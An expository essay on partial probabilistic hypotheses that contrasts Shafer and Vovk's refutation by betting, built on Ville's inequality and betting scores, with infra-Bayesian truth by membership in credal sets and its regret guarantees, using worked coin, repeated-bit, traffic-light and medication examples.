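# When is a partial world model right? Refutation by betting compared with infra-Bayesian truth

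## Partial hypotheses and two ways to judge them

A partial hypothesis limits the probabilities of what an observer will see without fixing all of them. The textbook hypothesis in statistics is complete. For example, "this coin is fair and its tosses are independent" gives an exact probability to every finite string of heads and tails. Much of what people know about the world is less exact. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a robot that works among people. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but only a set of probability distributions can describe the people, who may also change their behavior in response to what the robot did earlier.

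Two theories work with hypotheses of this kind. In game-theoretic probability, which Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk presented in their 2001 book *Probability and Finance*, a hypothesis sets prices for bets, and the evidence against it is the money a bettor makes at those prices. Appel and Kosoy have developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making, and in their more recent papers they use the names robust and imprecise learning. Its criterion is whether the probabilities that actually generate the observations belong to the set the hypothesis allows. The two criteria do not obviously agree.

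### A coin and a sequence of repeated bits

One partial hypothesis about a coin is that its chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6 on every toss. The hypothesis places no other restriction on the chance, which may stay at 0.5 forever, jump from one end of the interval to the other, or depend on all the earlier tosses.

The other example comes from *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017), where she calls partial hypotheses "incomplete models". In a sequence of bits, every second bit repeats the one before it. The first bit of each pair can be anything, such as a random bit, a constant, or the output of a program too complex for the observer to run. Kosoy thinks that a very complex environment can still have some simple features, and that a good forecaster should capture those features even if it can't predict the rest.

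Both hypotheses can be expressed with credal sets. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, define a credal set as a nonempty closed convex set of probability distributions. (Convex means that every weighted average of two members is also a member, and closed means that the set includes its boundary.) They trace the term to Levi and the general theory of such sets to Walley. For one toss of the coin, the credal set contains every distribution with a chance of heads in [0.4, 0.6]. For the repeated bits, the credal set changes from round to round. Before the first bit of a pair it contains all distributions on 0 and 1, and before the second bit it contains only the one that gives probability 1 to a repeat.

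A round-by-round hypothesis gives one credal set for the next observation after each history and imposes no other constraint. Some of the literature calls such hypotheses "rectangular". *Randomness and Imprecision* (De Cooman, Persiau and De Bock, 2023) studies the version for binary outcomes, called a forecasting system: a map from every finite string of past outcomes to an interval of probabilities. Both examples are round-by-round hypotheses. The hypothesis "the coin has one fixed chance of heads, unknown but in [0.4, 0.6]" is not, because it also requires the chance to be the same on every toss.

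The environment is the rule that gives the actual probabilities of the next observation, and it too may depend on the whole history. One environment for the coin has a chance of 0.6 after heads and 0.4 after tails. Another has a chance of 0.7 throughout, which violates the hypothesis.

Under a credal set, a payoff has a lower expectation, which is the smallest expected value over the distributions in the set, and an upper expectation, which is the largest. A ticket that pays 1 on heads has lower expectation 0.4 and upper expectation 0.6. A payoff of 3 on heads and −2 on tails has lower expectation 0, reached when the chance of heads is 0.4, and upper expectation 1, reached when it is 0.6. Lower expectations also explain why credal sets are required to be closed and convex. Kosoy (2024) points out in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* that adding the averages and the boundary of an arbitrary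 set leaves every lower expectation unchanged, so the requirement loses nothing.

A credal set is the simplest kind of belief in infra-Bayesianism. The general kind also attaches a constant to a distribution. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) also stresses this difference. Credal sets are enough for the coin and the repeated bits.

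### Why a prior does not do the same job

Putting a prior over the possible chances of heads, as a Bayesian might suggest, is not equivalent to using the credal set. The prior averages the possibilities into one distribution, and because the credal set is convex, that average is just one of its members. The Bayesian has therefore made a choice that the partial hypothesis leaves open.

For a single decision, the difference shows up in prices. Kosoy uses the Ellsberg paradox, an experiment in which an urn holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Under any prior, the values of a ticket that pays $100 on red and a ticket that pays $100 on black must add up to $100. Subjects usually value the two tickets equally, but lower than the same tickets for an urn with 50 balls of each color. No choice of priors can reproduce this pattern. If the chance of red may lie anywhere in [0.4, 0.6]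 and the decision-maker values each ticket by its worst case, each is worth $40.

Over many rounds the difference is larger. The next two examples and their figures are original calculations. Suppose a Bayesian's prior is spread evenly over coins with a *fixed* chance of heads in [0.4, 0.6], but the real chance alternates between 0.4 on odd tosses and 0.6 on even ones. Heads come up about half the time, so the Bayesian's predictions settle near 0.5. Someone who suspects the alternation can bet against those predictions and multiply her money by twenty in about 150 tosses, even though the chance of heads stayed within the interval on every toss.

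In the repeated-bits example, predicting 50:50 for the first bit of each pair adds a definite claim about bits that the hypothesis was meant to leave free. If nine in ten of these free bits happen to be 1, a bettor who guesses that proportion multiplies her money by twenty after about eight pairs. The hypothesis then looks badly wrong, although the second bit has repeated the first every time, as the intended rule requires. A credal set that allows every distribution over the free bits makes no claim about them, so a bettor has nothing to bet against there.

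### The betting game

To bet against a partial hypothesis one needs to know which bets it allows. The game has two players and goes in rounds. Shafer (2008), in *Using game-theoretic probability for probability judgment*, calls the bettor Skeptic and the player who determines the outcomes Reality. Skeptic starts with a capital of 1. In each round:

1. The hypothesis supplies a credal set for the next observation, given the history so far, and this set fixes the prices.
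2. Skeptic picks a gamble, that is, a gain or loss for each possible outcome, whose upper expectation is at most zero.
3. Reality reveals the outcome, and Skeptic's capital changes by the corresponding amount.

Skeptic may never go into debt, so she can only take gambles whose worst outcome her capital covers.

The condition in step 2 means that no distribution in the credal set expects Skeptic to gain. De Cooman and colleagues derive it by reading the interval [0.4, 0.6] as a commitment to buy a ticket on heads for 0.4 and to sell one for 0.6 (or on terms worse for Skeptic). They show that the gambles she can put together from such trades are exactly those with upper expectation at most zero. No trade is available at prices between 0.4 and 0.6. Under a complete hypothesis the buying and selling prices are the same, and the wider the gap between them, the fewer gambles are available to Skeptic.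 Shafer uses the phrase "limited betting offers" for the case where there is a gap.

The repeated bits show both extremes. Before the first bit of a pair, the upper expectation of a gamble is its best outcome, so every permitted gamble has a best outcome of zero or less, and Skeptic has no reason to bet. Before the second bit, a ticket that pays if the bit fails to repeat costs nothing, because the hypothesis gives that event probability zero. Skeptic can take as many of these tickets as she likes without risking any money, so a single failure to repeat can make her arbitrarily rich.

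If Skeptic fixes her strategy before play begins, her capital is a function of the outcomes. De Cooman and colleagues call this function a test supermartingale. It is a nonnegative process that starts at 1, and after any history, the upper expectation of its next value is at most its current value. The idea goes back to Jean Ville. According to *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (2009), his 1939 thesis brought martingales into probability theory and emphasized that they represent a bettor's capital.

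Ville also proved the inequality that makes such capital usable as evidence. In its version for partial hypotheses, the probability that Skeptic's capital *ever* reaches 1/a is at most a under any distribution the hypothesis allows. Suppose that the environment respects the hypothesis and that Skeptic stops betting as soon as her capital reaches 1/a. Her expected capital does not rise in any round, so it never exceeds its starting value of 1. If she had reached 1/a by some round with a probability greater than a, that event alone would contribute more than a × 1/a = 1 to the expectation, which is impossible. The bound holds for every number of rounds and therefore also for the whole infinite sequence. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) recounts that Ville called the result the theorem of gamblers' ruin. The name refers to a gambler who begins with one unit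 and plays on until he has won the casino's entire capital, which he has little chance of doing.

Ville's inequality is a mathematical result, and *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) warns that it does not by itself justify rejecting a hypothesis. Rejection also requires the principle that a singled-out event of very small probability will not happen. Shafer calls this Cournot's principle, after the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Cournot. In betting terms, if the prices are right, nobody will multiply the capital they risk by a large factor.

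### One bet against the coin

Suppose the coin's real chance of heads is 0.7 on every toss, so that the hypothesis [0.4, 0.6] is wrong, and Skeptic suspects this. A suitable bet for her, again an original illustration, is to spend a quarter of her capital on heads tickets at the price of 0.6 on every toss. This buys 5/12 of a ticket per unit of capital. Her capital is multiplied by 3/4 + 5/12 = 7/6 if heads comes up and by 3/4 if tails comes up. Each factor is the chance she suspects for that outcome divided by the closest chance the interval allows. For heads this is 0.7/0.6 = 7/6, and for tails it is 0.3/0.4 = 3/4.

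If the chance of heads is p, the expected factor per toss is 7p/6 + 3(1 − p)/4, or about 0.75 + 0.4167p. This rises with p and reaches exactly 1 at p = 0.6, so the bet has no expected profit for any p in [0.4, 0.6], as the rules require. This remains true if the chance varies within the interval, because the calculation covers one toss at a time.

The factors multiply, so the capital's long-run growth rate depends on the average *logarithm* of the factor. Natural logarithms are measured in nats.

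| Real chance of heads | Expected factor per toss | Average log growth per toss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.917 | −0.111 |
| 0.5 | 0.958 | −0.067 |
| 0.6 | 1.000 | −0.023 |
| 0.7 | 1.042 | +0.0216 |

When the chance of heads is 0.7, Skeptic gains an average of 0.7 ln(7/6) + 0.3 ln(3/4) ≈ 0.0216 nats per toss. Multiplying her capital by 20 takes ln 20 ≈ 3.00 nats, or about 139 tosses. For example, 140 tosses with exactly 98 heads multiply it by about 20.6. If the chance of heads had stayed inside the interval on every toss, this strategy would have had at most a 5 percent chance of ever multiplying her capital by 20, by Ville's inequality.

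The figure of 139 is an average rate. At that point the standard deviation of the log capital is about 2.4, nearly as large as the 3.0 nats, so one run may finish far ahead of another. In the row for 0.6, the typical capital shrinks toward zero, but a few very lucky runs keep the expected capital at 1. Ville's inequality limits how common such runs can be.

The same bet loses against a coin biased toward tails. A Skeptic who does not know the direction of the bias can put half her capital into this bet and half into the same bet on tails. To be sure of a twentyfold gain overall, she then needs one half to grow fortyfold, which takes about 171 tosses instead of 139.

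### Two criteria, and what regret has to do with them

In *refutation by betting*, a Skeptic bets at a partial hypothesis's prices, using a strategy fixed in advance because, with hindsight, anyone can name a bet that would have won. The hypothesis is refuted when the Skeptic's capital grows without bound.

Under *truth by membership*, a partial hypothesis is true when, after every history, the environment's actual probabilities for the next observation lie in the credal set the hypothesis gives for that history.

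In finite time, the strength of the evidence against a hypothesis is measured by the factor by which the Skeptic's capital has grown. Membership either holds or fails, and it depends on probabilities that nobody observes. The two criteria agree for the coin with a chance of 0.7, since the hypothesis is false by membership and the capital of the Skeptic above will almost surely grow without limit.

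A brief search in October 2026 found no published work that directly compares these two criteria. The closest was *Imprecise probability trees* (2008), which establishes a correspondence between Walley's theory of imprecise probabilities and Shafer and Vovk's game-theoretic probability. It does not cover infra-Bayesian learners, whose guarantees concern a quantity called regret.

Regret measures how much a learner loses by not knowing from the start which hypothesis is true. Kosoy and Pathak compare the learner with the best strategy for someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what the environment will do within its limits. Suppose that in each round an agent can take either a ticket that pays 1 on heads or a sure 0.3, and that it sees the toss either way. It considers two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is in [0.4, 0.6] and that it is in [0.1, 0.2]. If the first is true, the ticket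 pays at least 0.4 per round on average, which beats the sure 0.3, so the standard of comparison for 1,000 rounds is 400. An agent that spends some early rounds on the sure payment and expects to collect 390 has a regret of 10. If the actual chance of heads is 0.55, an agent that learns to take the ticket collects more than 400, and the surplus does not count against it. Under a good guarantee, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero.

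The standard of comparison comes from a hypothesis that is true in the membership sense, and its definition does not involve Skeptic's capital. The standard is modest because the learner is compared with what the hypothesis guarantees in the worst case, rather than with the action that would have turned out best in hindsight. Kosoy describes this as a consequence of assuming so little about the environment.

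## The case for judging a hypothesis by bets against it

No finite run of tosses strictly contradicts the claim that a coin's chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so something else has to connect the claim with what people observe. In the *Introduction* to *Probability and Finance*, Shafer and Vovk (2001) use a claim about gambling. They propose that no strategy for Skeptic, who bets at the stated prices, can both be certain to avoid bankruptcy and have a reasonable chance of multiplying her initial capital by a large factor. They call this the fundamental interpretative hypothesis. It is an extra claim that gives the prices a meaning in the world. It is not a theorem, since "reasonable chance" has no definition, but a Skeptic who gets rich is evidence against it.

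Shafer and Vovk also have a version for games that never end, in which Skeptic has no reasonable chance of becoming *infinitely* rich. They consider the finite version more useful in practice, because experience is finite, and the infinite version mathematically cleaner. People can set prices without adopting either version. In Bruno de Finetti's subjective theory of probability, for example, prices only express which risks a person is willing to take, so the person makes no claim that an outcome could refute. The argument for betting as a criterion concerns hypotheses that somebody puts forward as claims about the world.

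### From small probabilities to large winnings

The claim about Skeptic is Cournot's principle in betting terms. Shafer (2007) explains in *Game-Theoretic Probability and Defensive Forecasting* that, for a complete hypothesis, Ville proved it equivalent to the usual version about small probabilities. One direction is Ville's inequality, which shows that a large gain is improbable. In the other direction, for any event of probability ε or less, Skeptic has a strategy that multiplies her capital by at least 1/ε if the event happens. For example, the probability of ten heads in a row from a fair coin is 1/1,024. A Skeptic who stakes everything on heads at each toss doubles her money each time she wins, so after ten heads she has 1,024 times her initial stake.

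Under a partial hypothesis, the *upper* probability of an event plays this role. It is the lowest price at which Skeptic can guarantee herself a payment of 1 if the event happens, using the bets offered along the way. With the interval [0.4, 0.6], a ticket on heads costs 0.6, so ten heads in a row have an upper probability of 0.6^10, or about 0.006. If Skeptic stakes everything on heads on every toss, ten heads now multiply her capital by about 165.

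Shafer and Vovk call an event unlikely if its upper probability is close to zero and likely if its lower probability is close to one. They give values between these extremes little or no meaning in isolation. The interval for a single toss therefore predicts nothing about that toss, but it can be tested over many tosses: if heads keep coming up well over 60 percent of the time, Skeptic can get rich. This doesn't require the tosses to be independent, because the prices for each toss are set only after the previous one has landed.

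### No true probabilities needed

Truth by membership presupposes that the environment has actual probabilities. Shafer and Vovk are reluctant to assume this. They call the habit of treating something like the weather as the output of a chance mechanism "folk stochasticism". They think it leads statisticians to assume a full probability distribution for whatever they study, and to make it still more complicated when the data contradict it. In the betting game, Reality may choose the outcomes in any way. A scientist need only offer the prices she thinks are well justified, and if a Skeptic gets rich by betting at those prices, the scientist can withdraw some instead of adding more.

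If the laws of mechanics settle every toss of a coin, given the exact movement of the hand, then the chance of heads is 0 or 1 each time. Judged by membership, the hypothesis [0.4, 0.6] is therefore false on every toss. Yet people who can't measure the hand will make no money betting against it, and most of them would call it a good hypothesis. A defender of membership can reasonably reply that the environment's probabilities should be relative to some coarser description of the toss, but this requires choosing a description, which the betting criterion does not.

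The same freedom lets the criterion handle what Shafer and Vovk call open processes, which are subject to influences that nobody can model, even with probabilities. In their game, an Experimenter decides what each round is about, a Forecaster sets the prices, and Reality decides the outcome. In quantum mechanics, one of their examples, the physicist chooses which quantity to measure, and the theory gives probabilities for the result but not for the choice, so Skeptic can bet only on the result. The free bits in the repeated-bits example are open in the same way, since the hypothesis offers no useful bet on them.

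### Forecasts actually made

A weather forecaster who announces a chance of rain every evening draws on maps, experience and a computer program that is always under development. No forecaster has a single probability distribution, fixed at the outset, that gives all her announcements as conditional probabilities. Such a distribution would also have to include the forecasts she would have made after every sequence of weather that did not occur. For 30 days of rain or no rain, specifying it would take more than a billion separate numbers.

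In the 1980s the statistician Philip Dawid proposed the prequential principle, that an evaluation of forecasts should use only the forecasts actually made and the outcomes that followed. The betting game satisfies this principle because Skeptic's gains and losses depend only on those forecasts and outcomes.

For example, suppose two forecasters each announced a 30 percent chance of rain on every day of last month. After seven straight days of rain, one would have announced 90 percent and the other 10 percent, but no such week occurred. The same bets earn the same money against both. Membership can distinguish them, since it requires the right probabilities after *every* history. Whether ignoring this difference is an advantage of betting depends on the purpose. The hypothetical forecasts are irrelevant to judging a record, and usually unavailable. But someone planning for a wet week would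 still like to know which forecaster to listen to, and she can't learn that from the record.

Vovk (2024), in *The diachronic Bayesian*, extends the betting test to a forecaster who announces new probabilities for the whole remaining future every morning. The textbook rule for revising them is to condition on the latest observation. Vovk finds this utterly unrealistic for weather, because a serious forecaster will also have heard from weather stations around the globe, and no list of observations drawn up in advance could include everything he might learn. Vovk also proves that the natural consistency requirement, which forbids only gains that carry no risk of loss at all, does not restrict how forecasts from different days relate to each other.

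Vovk therefore uses a stronger test, in which Skeptic tries to make a large gain while risking only a small stake. She buys tickets on future weather at today's prices and can sell them at tomorrow's. Suppose a ticket on rain this Friday costs 0.20 on Monday and 0.30 on Tuesday. If she puts all her capital into it on Monday and sells on Tuesday, she makes 50 percent before anyone knows Friday's weather. One such rise proves little, since new information may have justified it. But if the forecaster's price rose by half in this way every week, she would multiply her capital by more than 25 in eight weeks. The forecasts would then be drifting in a predictable direction, and a forecaster who used his information well would have announced the higher price on Monday. Vovk works this out for complete forecasts over a finite number of rounds, not for partial hypotheses.

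### Evidence in finite time

Nobody sees an infinite sequence, so a criterion that could be applied only in the limit would have little practical use. In *Testing by betting* (2021), Shafer calls the factor by which a bettor's capital has grown her betting score. He suggests that a factor of 5 might merit attention and that 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. He contrasts this score with the p-value, the usual measure of evidence in statistics. A p-value of 0.01 corresponds to a hundredfold win by someone who knew the outcome before choosing the bet, and Shafer says that pretending to have known it would be cheating.

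Scores from successive bets multiply, and a scientist may look at her first results before she decides whether to run another experiment. She doesn't need a complete plan as long as she makes each bet before its outcome and never adds new money. Shafer imagines a scientist who tests 20 slightly different chemicals at the 5 percent level and finds an effect only with the last. If she staked $1 on each test, all or nothing, she lost her dollar 19 times and got $20 back once. She staked $20 in total, so her score is 1. With milder bets, she would have kept some credit for any earlier results that were promising. If each of the 20 tests had multiplied her capital by 1.2, her score would be about 38.

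There is no general rule for how large a score has to be to refute a hypothesis. In a 2026 article for the magazine *ERCIM News*, Shafer says that the required size depends partly on the players' reputation, and that cautious betting by an expert over many rounds is more persuasive than a careless bet that happened to win. The criterion is therefore less mechanical than a fixed significance level, and two people can agree on the score but disagree about whether the hypothesis has failed.

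### Why the strategy has to come first

The word "strategy" needs care, because for every sequence of heads and tails, some strategy would make Skeptic rich. The strategy is to stake everything, at each toss, on the next outcome in that sequence. Against the hypothesis [0.4, 0.6], a ticket on either side costs 0.6, so if the coin does produce the sequence, Skeptic's capital grows by a factor of 5/3 per toss. It reaches about 165 times her initial stake after ten tosses and about 27,000 times after twenty.

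Also, for every strategy, the sequences on which it makes the bettor infinitely rich have upper probability zero. The two statements are compatible because the winning strategy in the first depends on the sequence. A critic must name her strategy before seeing the tosses, because otherwise she could refute the coin hypothesis with any data.

Lotteries have the same structure. Each ticket is very unlikely to win, yet one does. Vovk (2026), in *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, notes that Andrei Kolmogorov addressed this in his 1933 foundation of probability theory. Kolmogorov warned that even if each of many statements is nearly certain, one can't conclude that all of them are true. Vovk reads this as a version of the requirement to specify the improbable event beforehand.

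Some hypotheses can withstand a critic with hindsight. In the repeated-bits example, Skeptic can't make money on a sequence that obeys the rule, even if she knows the sequence in advance, because a ticket on either value of a free bit costs 1 and pays at most 1. In general, a bettor who knows the sequence can become infinitely rich exactly when the product of the upper probabilities of the successive outcomes goes to zero. This happens for most hypotheses about chance, but not for ones that only forbid certain outcomes.

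Even specialists can overlook that the number of observations, n, may have to be chosen before the strategy. Shafer discusses measurement errors between −1 and 1 whose expected value is zero. He cites his and Vovk's 2019 book, *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Probability and Finance*, for a strategy that reaches 20 times the initial capital at every n for which the average of the first n errors is more than 2.72/√n from zero. This report's own check of the calculation supports a weaker claim, that for each n chosen beforehand there is a strategy that reaches 20 times the initial capital at that n if the average is that far from zero. For 100 errors, that means an average below −0.272 or above 0.272. No single strategy can do this for every n. Suppose a fair coin decides whether each error is +1 or −1. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the average will be more than 2.72/√n from zero at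 some n with probability 1, so such a strategy would be certain to multiply Skeptic's capital by 20. But by Ville's inequality, her chance of reaching that amount is at most 1/20.

### Many strategies in one

A critic usually suspects several things at once, and she can test them all with one strategy fixed in advance by dividing her money. Given a finite or infinite list of strategies, she assigns a fraction 1/(k(k + 1)) of her initial capital to the k-th one, so the first gets 1/2, the second 1/6, the third 1/12, and so on. These fractions add up to 1. She then bets each share according to its own strategy, and her total capital is the weighted sum of the individual capitals.

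The combination obeys the rules of the game. It can't go into debt, because none of its parts can. Each part's gamble has an upper expectation of at most zero, and the upper expectation of a sum is at most the sum of the upper expectations, so the combined gamble's upper expectation is also at most zero. If the k-th strategy becomes infinitely rich, so does the combination, because it includes a fixed fraction of that strategy's wealth. A hypothesis that withstands the combination therefore withstands every strategy on the list.

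Shafer uses averages of this kind to rule out several improbable events at once. They also underlie defensive forecasting, which chooses forecasts that a given betting strategy can't beat. The infinite version appears in a 2008 paper by Takeuchi, Kumon and Takemura, summarized on the Rutgers–Royal Holloway research group's *Working Papers* page. With a countable mixture, their gambler can exploit arbitrary patterns in how outcomes deviate from independent coin tosses.

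Mixing strategies causes a delay. If the bet on a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads is tenth on the list, it starts with 1/110 of the capital and has to grow by a factor of 2,200 before the total is sure to reach 20. At its average growth rate, this takes about 356 tosses instead of 139. For the measurement errors, a Skeptic can mix the strategies for n = 100, 200, 400 and so on to cover all of these points at once, but this widens the band. At the tenth point, after 51,200 errors, the average has to be 4.10/√n away from zero instead of 2.72/√n.

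This method works for any countable collection, meaning one that can be written as a numbered list, such as the collection of strategies that computer programs can carry out. It doesn't work for the collection that contains one strategy for every infinite sequence, which is uncountable, meaning too large to list. If uncountably many strategies all had positive shares, the shares would add up to more than any finite capital. Ten tosses, for example, have 1,024 possible sequences. A Skeptic who gives an equal share of her capital to the strategy for each sequence is sure to have one winner, but the winner turns 1/1,024 of her capital into only 165/1,024, and the other strategies lose their entire shares. She ends with about 16 percent of her starting capital, whichever sequence occurs.

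### Relative to the Skeptics tried

One objection to judging a hypothesis by bets is that its survival depends on the ingenuity of the Skeptics who bet against it, while its truth does not. Suppose the coin's chance of heads is 0.7 on odd tosses and 0.3 on even ones, so the hypothesis [0.4, 0.6] is wrong on every toss. A Skeptic who puts half her capital on a constant bias toward heads and half on a constant bias toward tails, with the bets from the earlier example, loses on average 0.067 nats per toss in each half. After 140 tosses she typically has less than a ten-thousandth of her stake, which makes the hypothesis look excellent. Another Skeptic, who bets on heads at odd tosses and tails at even ones, gains 0.0216 nats per toss and gets rich. If nobody had thought of her strategy, the hypothesis would have remained unrefuted despite being wrong.

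A mixture partly addresses this, since its list of strategies can include the alternating bet and many other patterns. But a list of strategies that look only at past tosses leaves out a bettor who watches the hand.

Shafer and Vovk make the meaning of a forecast relative to the knowledge of those who bet against it. They ask with respect to whose knowledge someone asserts that Skeptic won't get rich, and they observe that a person might offer her peers odds that she would not offer to better-informed observers. For example, a forecaster who knows only that it rains on three October days in ten might announce 30 percent every evening. Her neighbors will not get rich betting against her, but a meteorologist with a radar image will. On this view, her forecast was good against the neighbors and bad against the meteorologist, and it is a mistake to ask whether 30 percent was the true probability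 apart from what anyone knew. Shafer restricts his version of Cournot's principle in *ERCIM News* accordingly. If a forecaster has consistently withstood certain strategies, one may predict that he will withstand similar ones. Shafer describes this as a type of induction from past to future, and it gives no assurance about a strategy of a new kind.

The reply is convincing for forecasters, who have to do well with the information available, but less so for someone who must rely on a hypothesis in circumstances where no Skeptic has yet tested it. The relativity also matters more when a hypothesis survives than when it is refuted. By Ville's inequality, a strategy fixed beforehand that uses only the history on which the environment's probabilities depend is unlikely to win much if the environment belongs to the set. A large win is therefore evidence against the hypothesis by either criterion,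 while a loss shows only that one strategy failed.

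## The case for asking whether the environment belongs to the set

Most of learning theory assumes *realizability*, meaning that the true environment is one of the hypotheses the learner considers. This assumption is hard to defend for a learner that acts in the physical world. adamShimi (2021) points out in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* that such a learner is part of the world it tries to model, and so is smaller than that world, yet its hypotheses have to fit inside the learner. Even a true hypothesis would not help if it took too much computation to use. Appel and Kosoy add that a collection of hypotheses broad enough to include the exact laws of physics would be far too large to work with.

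How badly a learner does without realizability depends on the environment. Suppose a Bayesian believes that a coin has a fixed chance of heads and considers every value of that chance equally likely. After h heads in N tosses, her probability for heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(N + 2). If the coin alternates between heads and tails, her forecasts settle near 1/2, which is crude but tolerable. But suppose the coin produces one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After 1,023 tosses she has seen 682 tails and gives tails a probability of 0.67, but the next 1,024 tosses all come up heads. By the end of that run she gives heads a probability of 0.67, but the next 2,048 tosses all come up tails.

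In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor (Appel's pen name) and Vanessa Kosoy present infra-Bayesianism as a solution to this problem. An agent that can't hold a complete true hypothesis may still hold a coarse one. For the coin with the doubling runs, one such hypothesis is that every run lasts at least as long as the run before it. By a count made for this report, this determines 502 of the first 1,023 tosses and leaves the others open. The hypothesis is true, although it doesn't include the rule that generates the sequence.

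According to adamShimi, Kosoy's 2017 paper on incomplete models already had guarantees of this type for prediction accuracy, and infra-Bayesianism extends the idea to expected reward.

Appel and Kosoy find the older ways of relaxing realizability too limited. One adds an error term that grows with the distance between the environment and the learner's hypotheses. This usually requires a hypothesis that is approximately right everywhere, but realistic approximations tend to fail outside some region. Another lets the environment change adversarially between rounds, but within each round the reward still has to depend on the action in a simple way.

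### Hypotheses about actions

An observer of a coin needs one credal set per toss, but a decision-maker needs one for every action. In each round of Appel and Kosoy's framework, the agent chooses an action a, sees an observation o, and receives a reward r(a, o) between 0 and 1. It knows the function r. A hypothesis M, which they call a model, assigns a credal set M(a) to each action. An environment θ assigns a single distribution θ(h)(a) to each history h and action a. The environment is *consistent* with M, written θ ⊨ M, if

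θ(h)(a) ∈ M(a) for every history h and every action a.

M is then a true hypothesis. The condition covers actions the agent never takes as well as histories that never occur.

In this framework the set M(a) is the same in every round, but the credal sets for the repeated bits changed from one bit to the next. Counting each pair of bits as one round removes this difference, because the credal set then always contains all distributions over the pairs 00 and 11. Appel and Kosoy treat episodic tasks the same way, with each episode as one round. An action is a whole plan for the episode, and an observation is everything that happens during it.

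Under M, an action's worst-case expected reward is

f^M(a) = min over μ in M(a) of E_μ[r(a, o)],

and the maximin value of M is the largest of these numbers, max f^M. The regret of a learner π over T rounds is

REG(π, M, T) = max over θ ⊨ M of ( T · max f^M − E[r(a₁, o₁) + … + r(a_T, o_T)] ),

where the expectation is over the histories that π and θ produce together. The formula compares the learner with the maximin value in whichever consistent environment is worst for that learner.

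Kosoy illustrates these quantities with a small traffic example. One road runs from a residential area to the beach, another runs from the same area to the cinema, and a third crosses both. Every day a controller sets the lights at the two intersections, trying to keep the total waiting time low. The hypothesis fixes the average traffic on the crossing road and the average number of leisure trips, but not how those trips divide between beach and cinema. The division may depend on the weather, the films or the lights themselves, and it may change abruptly when a light lasts slightly longer.

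The following figures are original calculations using her formula for waiting time. Traffic on each road is a number between 0 and 1, and each phase of a light lasts between 30 and 120 seconds. The crossing road has an average traffic of 0.9, and the two leisure roads together have 0.2. The setting with the lowest worst-case waiting gives leisure drivers about 65 seconds of red at both intersections and crossing drivers 30. Total waiting, in seconds weighted by traffic, then averages 13.0 however the leisure trips are split between the beach and the cinema. This is the baseline for the learner's regret. A controller who knew that all of today's leisure trips were to the beach could reduce the waiting to 10.8, partly by keeping the cinema road on red for 120 seconds at a time. But if the drivers then chose the cinema, it would rise to 18.1.

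Appel and Kosoy don't use the stricter comparison with the best action in hindsight because, in a family of problems they cite, regret against that standard must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

Some hypotheses don't divide into separate rounds or episodes. Diffractor and Vanessa now recommend that newcomers read *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* by Brittany Gelb over their own sequence, and its hypotheses are *crisp causal laws*. A crisp causal law takes a whole policy, a rule for choosing an action after every history, and returns a credal set of distributions over infinite histories. Each law is built from a set of environments. Its credal set contains the distributions that result when the policy interacts with each environment, along with their averages and limits. "Crisp" means that the beliefs are plain credal sets, not the more general infradistributions. A policy's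 loss under the law is its largest expected loss over this credal set, and its regret is the amount by which that loss exceeds the smallest such loss that any policy achieves.

### Why a decision-maker wants membership

A regret guarantee is conditional. For every hypothesis in the learner's class, if the hypothesis is true, the learner's total reward will fall short of T times the hypothesis's maximin value by at most a stated amount. The learner never has to find out whether the hypothesis is true, so being unable to observe the environment's probabilities matters less here than it does for a scientist who wants to decide whether a theory is true.

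Membership also covers actions nobody has tried. In another of Kosoy's examples, a doctor chooses a patient's medication every month. Studies have shown how the chance of one symptom depends on the dose, except for a number θ that varies between patients. A second symptom is unpredictable, and the hypothesis puts no constraint on it. To add illustrative figures, suppose the chance of the first symptom at dose x is 0.1 + θ(0.8 − 0.6x), where x = 1 is the full dose. If the patient has the symptom in 40 percent of months at half the full dose, θ is about 0.6, and the chance at the full dose should be about 22 percent. Bets on past months can only have tested the hypothesis at the doses the doctor prescribed, but the decision about the full dose depends on the hypothesis being right at that dose too.

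The same issue arises with future rounds. One of Appel and Kosoy's examples is an AI system that manages an investment portfolio while other traders study its behavior and try to profit from it. Skeptic's failure to make money so far does not protect the system from a trader who is waiting for the portfolio to grow. A hypothesis that is true in the membership sense also holds in the histories in which that trader acts. A worst-case guarantee for all T rounds needs a premise this strong, but a hypothesis about every possible history is harder to get right than one about the history that occurs.

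### Several true hypotheses at once

Enlarging the credal sets of a true hypothesis gives another true hypothesis. Several can therefore be true at the same time, and the one that allows every distribution is always true. Truth alone is thus worth little to a decision-maker, who also needs a high maximin value. In the traffic example, all four of these hypotheses are true:

| What the hypothesis fixes | Best red phase for leisure drivers (seconds) | Guaranteed limit on average waiting |
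|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 30.0 |
| Crossing traffic averages 0.9 | 30 | 28.5 |
| Leisure traffic averages 0.2 | 69 | 13.9 |
| Both averages | 65 | 13.0 |

Used alone, the average for the crossing road improves the guarantee by only 1.5, while the average for the leisure roads gives most of the improvement that the two give together. A coarse hypothesis can therefore be nearly as good as a finer one, provided it is about something that matters for the choice.

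The learner doesn't need to know which of its hypotheses is the most valuable. Suppose its regret is low for every hypothesis in its class. The actual environment is consistent with each true hypothesis, so the learner's average reward must at least come close to the maximin value of each of them, including the highest. Appel and Kosoy point out that such a learner will therefore exploit a non-adversarial environment. However, the guarantee applies only to hypotheses in the class. If the class contained the two single averages but not their combination, the learner would secure a limit of 13.9 rather than 13.0.

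### Has the realizability assumption gone away?

A class that includes the hypothesis allowing everything always contains a true hypothesis, so realizability in the sense of membership is trivial. The substantive assumption is that the class contains a true hypothesis that is also useful. Critics can fairly ask whether this is any easier to justify than the assumption it replaces.

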